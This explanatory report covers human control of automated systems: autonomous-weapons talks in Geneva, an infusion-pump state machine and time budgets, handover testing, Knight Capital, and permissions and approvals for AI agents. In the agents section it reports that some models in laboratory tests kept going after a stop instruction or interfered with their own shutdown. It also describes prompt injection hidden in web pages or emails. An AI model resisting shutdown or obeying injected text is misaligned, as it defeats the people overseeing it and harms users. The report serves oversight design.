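Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Liu and Xu report that the United States objects to it as subjective and vague, though the American phrase, "appropriate levels" of human judgment, is hardly more precise. "Control" suggests that someone can still influence the weapon after launch, while a commander can exercise "judgment" entirely beforehand.

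#### Nuclear weapons

On nuclear weapons, the United States and China have come closer to naming a function that only people may perform. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, is not a treaty, and does not provide for inspections.

A president who must decide within minutes depends on what warning systems report. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. He had no authority to launch. If software had done his job and passed on the warning as confirmed, a person would still have decided whether to retaliate, so the arrangement would have complied with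 the 2024 wording.

The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. That wording would cover Petrov's job and would be the better model for an agreement, although other countries could hardly check whether an analyst had examined a warning or only forwarded it.

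#### The decision in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. At the review conference in 2021, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, they could agree only to recognise principles from 2019, under which people must remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. This basic command rule does not specify what the responsible person must know or be able to do.

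The next review conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new restrictions by itself.

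Few participants in this debate want to ban every autonomous weapon. The main positions are:

- **Binding prohibitions and restrictions.** The International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants much the same. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed immediate negotiations on a binding agreement, and 163 states had supported a call to negotiate in a UN General Assembly committee in October.
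- **Non-binding standards.** The United States argued in 2021 that a non-binding text could clarify what existing law requires and encourage responsible behaviour.
- **No new obligations.** LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes Russia as the most active opponent of stricter limits in Geneva. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with large numbers of drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.
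- **A narrow ban.** China has supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition includes the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would cost little.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, and blamed earlier failures on states that exploit the consensus rule. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty influenced even some countries that never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, have since left it, which suggests that such treaties are fragile when members fear an opponent that has not joined.

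### Control by limits set in advance

The strongest military argument against requiring a person to approve every shot is that there may not be enough time. Suppose a warship detects twelve missiles 25 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres per second and due to arrive in about 83 seconds. An officer who approved each interception separately would have about seven seconds per missile, even before allowing for the interceptors' flight time. Under Regulation 157, a driver normally has longer than that to respond before the car begins to stop.

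Approval under such pressure may also mean as little as the credit manager's signature on a batch of refusals. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as a missile, and the crew had very little time to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

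A person can still control a weapon by limiting in advance what it may attack, where and for how long. A warship's captain can switch on its automatic defence only when an attack is likely, restrict it to fast objects flying towards the ship, and switch it off when an airliner is due. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator before continuing. The MASS Code takes the same approach to autonomous ships, through their operational envelopes and fallback states.

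Albrecht and colleagues call this arrangement "human-in-command" because people decide only when and how to use the system. They consider it incompatible with meaningful human control, since nobody controls the individual decisions. They conclude that if responsibility for each death is essential, armies should use AI only to support people who make the decisions.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a less demanding account. As Liu and Xu summarise it, control requires a decision mechanism that responds to the reasons for and against an action, and a person to whom the mechanism belongs. Nobody has to operate the system continuously. On this account, limits set in advance can be enough if they exclude situations in which the weapon could fail to respond to an important reason not to attack.

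That works well for missiles over open sea, because almost nothing that could happen in those 83 seconds would make it wrong to shoot one down. It works badly for people, because a target may surrender, be wounded or turn out to be a civilian, and the weapon would have to detect this. This difficulty supports the proposal to prohibit weapons that target people, as does the belief that a machine should not decide to kill.

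In Ukraine, both sides use drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone when jamming cuts the radio link. The drone acts alone for only a few seconds and against one vehicle, so the pilot has decided nearly everything. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for "military trucks" over a whole day leaves far more to the machine. Its commander may have checked the area at dawn, but a field hospital could open there at noon and receive its supplies in the same type of truck.

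Shorter missions and smaller areas reduce this risk but require more launches and more planning. The weapon also needs a default action for when it reaches a limit. An operator cannot give more time to a drone that has lost its link, so the drone has to break off the attack by itself, and its designers must make sure that it does so even if its navigation is being jammed too.

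## Building and testing the means to take back control

A drone that must break off an attack by itself needs a tested way to do so, and any system that a person may want to interrupt needs a tested way to be interrupted. TS 8200, the international standard on controllability, covers this work from design to final testing. Engineers list the system's states, mark the safe ones, choose the control points and decide who may use them. They then specify how control is transferred, check that there is enough time for the transfer, and test the result.

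A hospital painkiller pump illustrates the steps. After surgery, a patient can press a button for a dose of an opioid, and the pump limits how much she gets. She can still get too much, which slows her breathing and can kill her. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* puts the incidence of this complication at 2.3 per cent. Nurses check on patients at intervals, but each visit rouses the patient, who may then breathe faster for a while and seem better than she is.

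*Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, lecture slides by Mangharam and Pappas from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a safeguard in which a supervisor program reads the patient's blood oxygen from a sensor and stops the pump when the level falls too far. The program could be a fixed rule or an AI model that predicts trouble from several signals. Engineers go through the same steps in both cases.

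### The states and the moves between them

ISO and IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the system's job, last long enough to test, be observable, for example in a log, and have a defined way to enter it. The supervised pump could have five such states. These states and the events that lead from one to another form a state machine. The times in the table are illustrative.

| State | Safe? | What ends it |
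|---|---|---|
| Supervised delivery: the program lets the pump respond to the patient's button | Yes, while the readings are fresh | Low oxygen, missing readings or a pause command leads to hold; a nurse's request leads to handover |
| Handover: the program stays in charge while the pump shows the nurse the readings, recent doses and any alarm | Yes, for up to a minute | The nurse's confirmation leads to manual delivery; without it, the pump returns to supervised delivery; low oxygen leads to hold |
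| Manual delivery: the nurse sets the doses | Yes, while she is with the patient | Low oxygen, or ten minutes without a sign of the nurse, leads to hold; she can also hand back to the program if it has fresh readings |
| Hold: no opioid flows and an alarm sounds | Yes, for a limited time, because the pain returns | A nurse who has examined the patient restarts delivery |
| Out of control: the pump ignores commands | No | Someone closes the clamp on the tube, which leads to hold |

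Engineers can check such a table by assuming, for each row, that nobody acts. The pump should then either keep working safely or end up in hold. Only the last row fails this check, so its exit is a clamp that works without software.

A common mistake is to list only the modes shown on the screen. If the program has sent a stop command that never reached the pump, the screen may show "hold" while opioid still flows. The mistake shows up when the program's record doesn't match the amount of drug the pump has used. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) makes the same point about factories, where an AI agent should compare its record of commands with the device's observed state before trying again.

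### Control points and who may use them

The next step is to give each controller a span of control. For the pump, this could look as follows:

- Anyone at the bedside may close the clamp or press pause.
- The supervisor program may pause the pump but not restart it after a hold.
- A nurse may restart the pump and take over dosing within the prescribed limits.
- Only a prescriber may change those limits.

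More people can stop the pump than can start it, because a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong start. In the UK version of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, the chapter *General Organisational Requirements* requires trading firms to keep compliance staff in constant contact with whoever can operate the emergency stop, or to give those staff direct access to it.

Permissions can also conflict. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* describes two agents that may both use a device but request operations that its current state does not allow. For example, a pharmacy program might raise the dose limit while the supervisor is pausing the pump. Designers therefore need a fixed order of priority, with a stop overriding everything else. Without one, the log will show commands alternating within seconds.

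The nurse asks for control and confirms that she has it, and only then does the program release its control points. The handover should be atomic, which ISO and IEC define as guaranteed either to happen or not to happen, so that the nurse gets her whole span or none of it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, would have the system tell her, before she confirms, its current state, the hazard, the task under way, its own limitations, the available actions and the time left. The system would also log who had control, when this changed, and whether the new controller actually took over.

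In a badly built handover, the program and the nurse may each leave the other to act. The log then contains periods when neither or both were in control.

### What a stop command cannot do

Designers have to define the state a system should end up in after a stop command, because standing still is dangerous for some machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions robots that are balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may have to retreat, put down its load or support itself before stopping.

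According to TS 8200, a system that fails to reach the intended state may return to the previous one and try again. This would be the wrong default for an opioid pump that has failed to stop, because in its previous state the pump was delivering the drug. The alarm should instead prompt staff to close the clamp.

An insulin pump has no simple safe state, as Mangharam and Pappas point out, since too much and too little insulin are both dangerous. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes a fallback for a pump that normally adjusts insulin to readings from a glucose sensor. After more than 5 minutes without readings, the pump switches to Safe Basal mode, in which it gives a steady background dose. It alerts the user to the lost signal after 30 minutes and changes to manual mode after 90. In manual mode the pump still gives a background dose that the user has programmed, so a user who sleeps through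 the change continues to receive insulin.

Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes one example. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades within 45 minutes. The SEC found that by the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

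The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. This would have prevented further trades at Knight, but would not have reversed those already made. A trading system is therefore in a safe state only if the firm's positions are also small enough to sell off without ruining the firm. The system has to enforce this limit all the time, because no command can restore it once it has been exceeded.

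### The time budget

A person can take back control only if the hazard leaves enough time for the problem to be detected, for the person to be alerted, reorient (understand the situation again) and act, and for the action to take effect. Mangharam and Pappas give worst-case delays for automatically stopping the painkiller pump. The figures for the nurse are illustrative.

| Step | Automatic stop | Stop by a nurse |
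|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports low oxygen | 1 s | 1 s |
| The message crosses the network | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| The program reacts | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| The nurse hears the alarm and reaches the bed | – | 90 s |
| She works out what is wrong | – | 20 s |
| The command reaches the pump | 0.1 s | 3 s |
| The pump stops | 2 s | 2 s |
| The patient's body responds | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 13.8 s | 126.7 s |

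The time available is the shortest time in which a patient can go from the alarm level to a critical level. Mangharam and Pappas model the oxygen level as falling quickly at first and then more slowly towards a minimum. If H is the alarm level, K the critical level, M the minimum and a the rate of the fall, the time available is

(1/a) × ln((H − M) / (K − M)).

Suppose the alarm sounds at 90 per cent oxygen saturation, 80 per cent is critical, the level would settle at 60 per cent without help, and a is 0.01 per second. The time available is 100 × ln(30/20), or about 41 seconds. The automatic stop would finish with 27 seconds to spare, while the nurse would arrive about 86 seconds too late. The pump therefore has to stop by itself, and the nurse comes to treat the patient.

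The result depends heavily on the patient. If her oxygen falls three times as fast, she has 13.5 seconds, and even the automatic stop is slightly too slow. The ten seconds allowed for the body's response also look short, since an opioid such as morphine can keep slowing breathing for many minutes after a dose. A hospital would have to determine the response time for each drug, and might have to set the alarm level higher or rely on a drug that reverses the effect.

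The stop command may also get lost. Mangharam and Pappas replace it with a permission to run for a limited time, which the program keeps renewing. If the network fails, the permission runs out and the pump stops. In the example, the permission's length is added to the 13.8 seconds, so it may be at most 27 seconds. *Model-driven safety analysis of closed-loop medical systems* (Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, 2014) presents this kind of design as safe under network failure. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a variant by Kim and colleagues, in which each device receives a list of modes in advance. If new commands don't arrive, the device steps through the list and ends in a fail-safe mode.

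A short permission also has a drawback, because a brief network fault then leaves a patient in pain without a dose. *Closed-Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* describes a similar trade-off in treating heart rhythm disorders, where intervening too late can be fatal and intervening too much also does harm.

In trading, the hazard can develop faster than any person can respond. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Even with an alert within five seconds, as EU rules require, a trader who then needed two minutes to understand the problem and stop the system would have been left with positions of about $300 million. An automatic limit of $50 million would have blocked further orders after about 20 seconds.

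Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but the tool could not block orders, according to Quimbee's case summary *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Staff searched for the fault while trading continued. At one point they removed the new software from seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to those servers. They were able to intervene but could not see the state of the system well enough to choose the right action.

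Time budgets most often fail because designers use average times or leave out the time people need to reorient. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends looking at the slowest responses and missed deadlines across the whole chain. A time budget also fails if nobody reads the alert. The SEC found that Knight Capital's systems sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened. According to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the firm had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Organizations can find such failures before an accident by recording when people open and act on each alert.

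Sometimes nobody is there to respond. ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, measures controllability by whether a driver can avoid harm in time. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes requiring the system itself to meet the same time limit in driverless cars.

### When to transfer control

If there is enough time for a person to take over, the next question is whether it is worth it. Control should pass to the person if

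expected loss if the machine continues > expected loss under the person + cost of the transfer + cost of the delay.

The expected loss from an error is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. ISO and IEC count the time, energy, material and other resources a control uses among its costs, along with its effects on the surroundings.

Suppose a trading program has to sell a large block of shares in a market unlike any in its training data. An error would cost $500,000. The firm can hold the order while it calls a trader, but the falling price costs it about $1,500 a minute.

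| Item | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The program continues | 4% × $500,000 | $20,000 |
| The trader decides | 1% × $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Transfer: the trader's time | – | $200 |
| Transfer: the trader misreads the situation | 0.5% × $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Delay of 3 minutes | 3 × $1,500 | $4,500 |

The last four items add up to $12,200, so the firm should transfer control. If the trader needed ten minutes, the total would be $22,700, and the program should continue. The break-even point is a little over eight minutes.

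The 4 per cent is the least reliable figure. If it is the program's own estimate, it may be far too low, because a learned model can be confident about cases unlike any in its training data. Engineers should base the figure on the program's actual errors in similar cases. If they don't, the firm will find expensive mistakes in its records from cases where the program never asked for help.

An expected-loss calculation can give the same result for a small chance of ruin as for a large chance of a modest loss. A firm that could not survive an error needs a fixed limit, whatever the result. The rule applies only to functions that the law lets a machine perform.

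### Why one transfer is often not enough

The calculation assumes that the trader answers. Suppose she answers within three minutes in 70 per cent of cases and is otherwise away for an hour. If the firm holds the order until she answers, the long absences raise the expected loss to about $37,900. If the program asks her but takes back control after three minutes without an answer, the expected loss is about $16,000, which is also less than the $20,000 expected if the program decides alone.

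Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed the general version of this idea in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after a failure in their own office. At the University of Southern California, each researcher had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. In the first version, an agent that asked its user for a decision would wait indefinitely for the answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent acted alone. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

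Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with planned sequences of actions. An agent may transfer control to a user, take it back, or gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting once. They compare sequences by calculating a value for each, where higher is better, from four factors: the quality of each party's decisions, the probability that a person answers by a given time, the harm from waiting, and the harm and benefit of gaining time.

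| Situation | Agent decides alone | Ask and wait | Ask, then take back | Ask, postpone, then take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user at the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | about −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

When the user is nearby, asking her and then taking back control works much better than either simple strategy. When she is away and many people are waiting, asking doesn't help, and postponing a large meeting makes things worse. The values are hugely negative because the penalty for waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the values.

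An agent should take back control when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the person's better decision. If the chance of an answer stays the same and the loss from each extra minute does not grow, the agent should keep waiting, because its situation never changes.

To find out whether their office was a special case, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer. If waiting did little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. If the harm from waiting rose fast, it was usually best to ask briefly and then act. In between, longer sequences were often best. These differences explain why a fixed time limit worked for some meetings and failed badly for others.

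The new agents ran for months in 2000 and never repeated the earlier serious mistakes, although the researchers were judging their own system. The agents' parameters were estimates of how people behave in one office. If the estimated response time is wrong, the agent takes back control too early or too late, so users often reverse its decisions or colleagues are left waiting.

The last step of a sequence needs particular care. The office agents could end by deciding for themselves, because a wrongly cancelled meeting is only a nuisance. The painkiller pump should hold, call a nurse, call a second nurse, and stay in hold if neither comes. Where the law requires a person to decide, the program cannot make the decision even if nobody responds. If a manager does not respond to a flag that proposes dismissing a warehouse worker, the sequence has to end with the worker still employed.

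Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend this kind of planning for today's AI agents, which also have to wait for slow answers from people, sometimes while actions they have started continue. They warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that passing a decision to someone without enough context, time or expertise achieves nothing. A realistic estimate of the drawbacks of handing over a decision includes both problems.

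### Testing the handover

Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need in practice. A pump that stops within the specified two seconds passes verification, but it fails validation if nurses cannot tell from the display why it stopped.

TS 8200 divides controllability testing into several parts. Functional tests check the transitions in the state machine, including those that should be impossible. For example, a tester would try to restart the pump from hold without a nurse, or to take control with a pharmacist's login. Non-functional tests measure how well the transitions work, such as how long a stop takes when the network is overloaded or twenty alarms sound at once. In retrospective validation, the organisation examines records of real operation to see whether the controls worked as intended.

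Computer models can cover more cases than physical tests. Mangharam and Pappas used a program that searches a simplified model of the pump, network and patient for any path to a forbidden state. They checked, among other things, that the patient can never reach the critical region and that the pump stops if she enters the alarm region. Such a proof holds only for the modelled patient. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* therefore requires verification claims to include both the property and the conditions under which it holds.

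Mangharam and Pappas also show why the choice of patients matters. They programmed five insulin guidelines from one hospital and tested them on 30 simulated people with diabetes. The guidelines were not always effective, and some simulated patients' blood sugar fell dangerously low or swung widely. An average over all 30 could have hidden these cases.

The hardest part to test is uncertainty during the transfer of control. The system may be unable to detect whether the person has noticed the request or only touched the button to silence the alarm, and the person may not know whether the system has given up control or whether the screen is up to date. Testers can create these situations by freezing the display while the pump runs, having a nurse confirm and then walk away, or cutting the network after the request but before the confirmation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends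 deliberately introducing such faults, including wrong sensor readings, low power and delayed signals, and checking whether the system detects the fault, contains it and falls back properly.

The survey's way of counting results is also useful for handovers, because it separates success from safety:

- In a safe success, the nurse takes over, examines the patient and sets a suitable dose.
- In a safe failure, she does not take over and the pump goes into hold.
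- In an unsafe success, she takes over within seconds and restarts the opioid without looking at the patient.
- In an unsafe failure, she does not take over and the pump keeps running.

The third result would score high on a test that measured only how quickly nurses took over. The tests also need people who are busy with other work and, unlike most volunteers in driving simulators, do not expect an alarm. Otherwise the results will be clearly better than the hospital's records of real alarms.

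### How many clean tests are enough

If the nurses perform many handovers without a failure, a simple formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Let p be the probability that a handover fails. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n.

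If 300 handovers in a row succeed, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent or higher would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 handovers without a failure. If one of the 300 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the hospital would need about 475 handovers in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1 per cent.

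The formula applies only to the conditions included in the trials. If all 300 took place on the day shift with a working network, the result does not cover nights or network faults. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of four conditions, the hospital needs about 300 clean trials in each.

Repeated trials by the same person are less independent than they may seem. If ten nurses each perform 30 handovers, a nurse who understands the display will probably succeed all 30 times, so the hospital learns mainly about those ten people. Even if all ten succeed, up to about 26 per cent of the hospital's nurses might still be unable to use the display.

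Testers can also mistakenly count trials in which no handover was needed. For example, Nolla Health's acne app in Utah must refer every case that needs a physician among its first 100 patients. If there are five such cases, only those five test whether the app hands over when it should. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because the 3/n formula is too rough for such small numbers.) The regulator could get a better estimate by adding stored cases known to need a physician.

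A failure rate below 1 per cent may still be too high. At that rate, a hospital group with 10,000 handovers a year could have nearly 100 failures, and whether this is acceptable depends on how often the automatic hold catches them.

Records from normal operation can add many more trials, but they need the same caution. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a lack of recorded harm may be due to limited use, careful operators, incomplete reporting or chance. A hospital should therefore also count near misses, unexpected stops and repeated attempts to take control, which happen more often than injuries and can reveal a weakness earlier.

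### Testing again after changes

The 300 clean handovers apply only to the version the nurses tested. A new AI model, sensor, display or alarm sound may change how the pump behaves or how people respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests analysing the impact of every safety-relevant change, running targeted tests after small changes and evaluating the system again after changes to its core behaviour or physical powers. Similarly, the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), the British regulator's text of the rules on algorithmic trading, requires firms to set out how they develop and test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. Firms may disagree with the regulator about which updates are substantial.

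Systems that continue to learn during use are harder to test, because each day's version is new and nobody can run 300 handovers a day. TS 8200 has separate requirements for them. One practical approach is to let the model learn in the background but release a new version only every few months, after testing. Another is to keep the stop function, the time limits and the clamp outside the learned part, so that their tests remain valid when the model changes. This does not cover the nurse's side of the handover, because she has to relearn what an alarm usually means if the new model raises alarms in different situations.

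The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) treats such drift as a separate testing problem. If the ward admits older patients or the hospital switches to a stronger opioid, the time budget will no longer be right. Early signs are a rising number of holds or nurses overriding the program more often.

An organisation should also check that every machine runs the version it tested. Knight had installed its new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, and the orders sent to it started the 45 minutes of faulty trading.

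## Software agents that act on a user's behalf

A general software agent uses a language model to choose each step as it goes, and acts through tools such as email, a web browser, a file system or a payment account. Engineers can test every command a painkiller pump accepts because the list is short, but a general agent has no such list. An office manager might tell her agent to get everything ready for Thursday's supplier meeting. The agent may read her calendar, search old emails, compare prices and book a room. It may also write to the supplier, which she did not intend.

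A software agent chooses its functions while it works, so nobody can list them beforehand and look up the legal limit on each. The organisation has to attach its limits to the agent's tools instead, as permissions that define which data the agent may use, which actions it may take, up to what amount and with whose approval. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that firms must keep enforcing these permissions as their systems change. Many of a firm's agents may also run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

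Agents now also work for longer without supervision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. By August, the company was recommending newer models for tasks that take hours.

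Agents can also pass parts of a task to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that each agent in the chain may carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can spread unchecked. A sub-agent should therefore get only the access its part of the task requires.

### Limiting access and asking for approval

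The most dependable way to control an agent is to limit what it can access. The office manager can give it a login that can read her mailbox but not send mail, access to one project folder, and a payment card with a monthly limit. The mail server and the bank enforce these limits, so they hold even if the model misunderstands its task. Programmers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep mistakes from spreading. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and found that many show the user that a sandbox is in place, but few show whether it is still intact.

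Withdrawing access during a task blocks the agent's next request but does not cancel one that a server has already accepted. Some services issue access passes that stay valid for a fixed period, so the withdrawal may not take effect until the pass runs out. Withdrawing access may also leave a job half done, with some files moved and the rest still in the old folder.

An approval step makes the agent wait for a person before it takes a consequential action. If the person refuses, there is nothing to reverse. But other parts of the task may continue while the agent waits, and circumstances may change. If the agent asks at nine o'clock to send a price offer and the manager approves it at five, the price may be out of date. An approval should therefore cover one exact action, including the recipient, text and amount, and lapse if any of these changes or too much time passes.

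The person also has to see the action itself, such as the finished email. In the student experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, 15 of the 20 participants asked for better previews. One participant had told the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have paused for a final review. Pochampally and colleagues call this unease about a competent but unapproved action "delegation regret".

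### Stopping, taking over, undoing and logging

An interruption is useful only if the software handles the actions already under way. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the agent should abort them at once or finish the current step. For most office work, a reasonable rule is for the agent to start nothing new, cancel anything queued, finish a step that would do harm if left incomplete, and then list what it has done. The stop also has to reach any sub-agents, scheduled jobs and programs the agent has started, or they will keep running. Stopping the agent does not recall an email that has already been delivered.

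A stop button for a software agent should act outside the model, on the program that carries out the model's requests. It should end that program, empty its queue and withdraw its logins. The button then works whatever the model produces. Typing "stop" into the chat is less reliable, because the model has to process the message, possibly only after the current step ends, and then comply. In laboratory tests, some models have continued after an instruction to stop, or have interfered with their own shutdown. An earlier instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything" can also get lost, because in long tasks the software often condenses older parts of the conversation to save space.

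In a takeover, the user performs a step herself, such as logging in to the bank, and then hands control back. The agent must not act on the page while she does this, and must read it again afterwards because she may have changed something. Some agents also have a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as banks, in which they continue only under the user's direct supervision. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, stops taking its regular screenshots in this mode, which protects the user's privacy. But Feng and colleagues doubt that users will pay attention when they are supposed to watch.

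Only some actions can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, deleting a database or making a financial trade. Designers can make more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding each outgoing email for a minute. Side effects are harder to reverse. If an agent deletes a meeting and the manager restores it, the guests will still have received a cancellation. The manager should also stop the agent before undoing anything, or it might repeat the action.

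A log shows the user what state the work is in after the agent is stopped, but it has no effect on an action under way. The program that carries out the actions should write the log, because the agent's own summary may be incomplete. In the student experiment, eight of the 20 participants were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule as a file in their folder. Each entry should contain the exact action, the time, the permission it relied on, the person who approved it, and the other system's reply.

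### How people use approvals

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to carry out an action. This figure alone does not show carelessness, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. They seem to make a real choice when they see a whole plan, and much less often when they see a single command.

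Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a programming task with the agent. At one point, the display showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. A separate program that automatically checks each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

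The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because people use an agent more when it interrupts them less.

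Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session.

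In the February study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary, and advises lawmakers not to require approval of every action.

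The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that interpretation. In 32 per cent, users wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were steering the work, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous action. Most were also programmers, who can test the result and restore an earlier version, while an office manager cannot test an email to a customer in this way.

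Approval can still work if the agent asks rarely. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, were irreversible. At that rate, an office agent that took 250 actions a day would need approval for an irreversible action about twice a day. The estimate is rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions. The share would also be higher for an agent that mainly writes to customers. For the remaining actions, the rule for transferring control determines when asking is worthwhile.

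The software developer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safer. He notes, though, that the automatic check still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He is more concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page, email or other text that it reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. Willison wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. For an agent that reads emails from strangers, limiting access seems the better main safeguard, with approval as an addition.

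### China's three tiers

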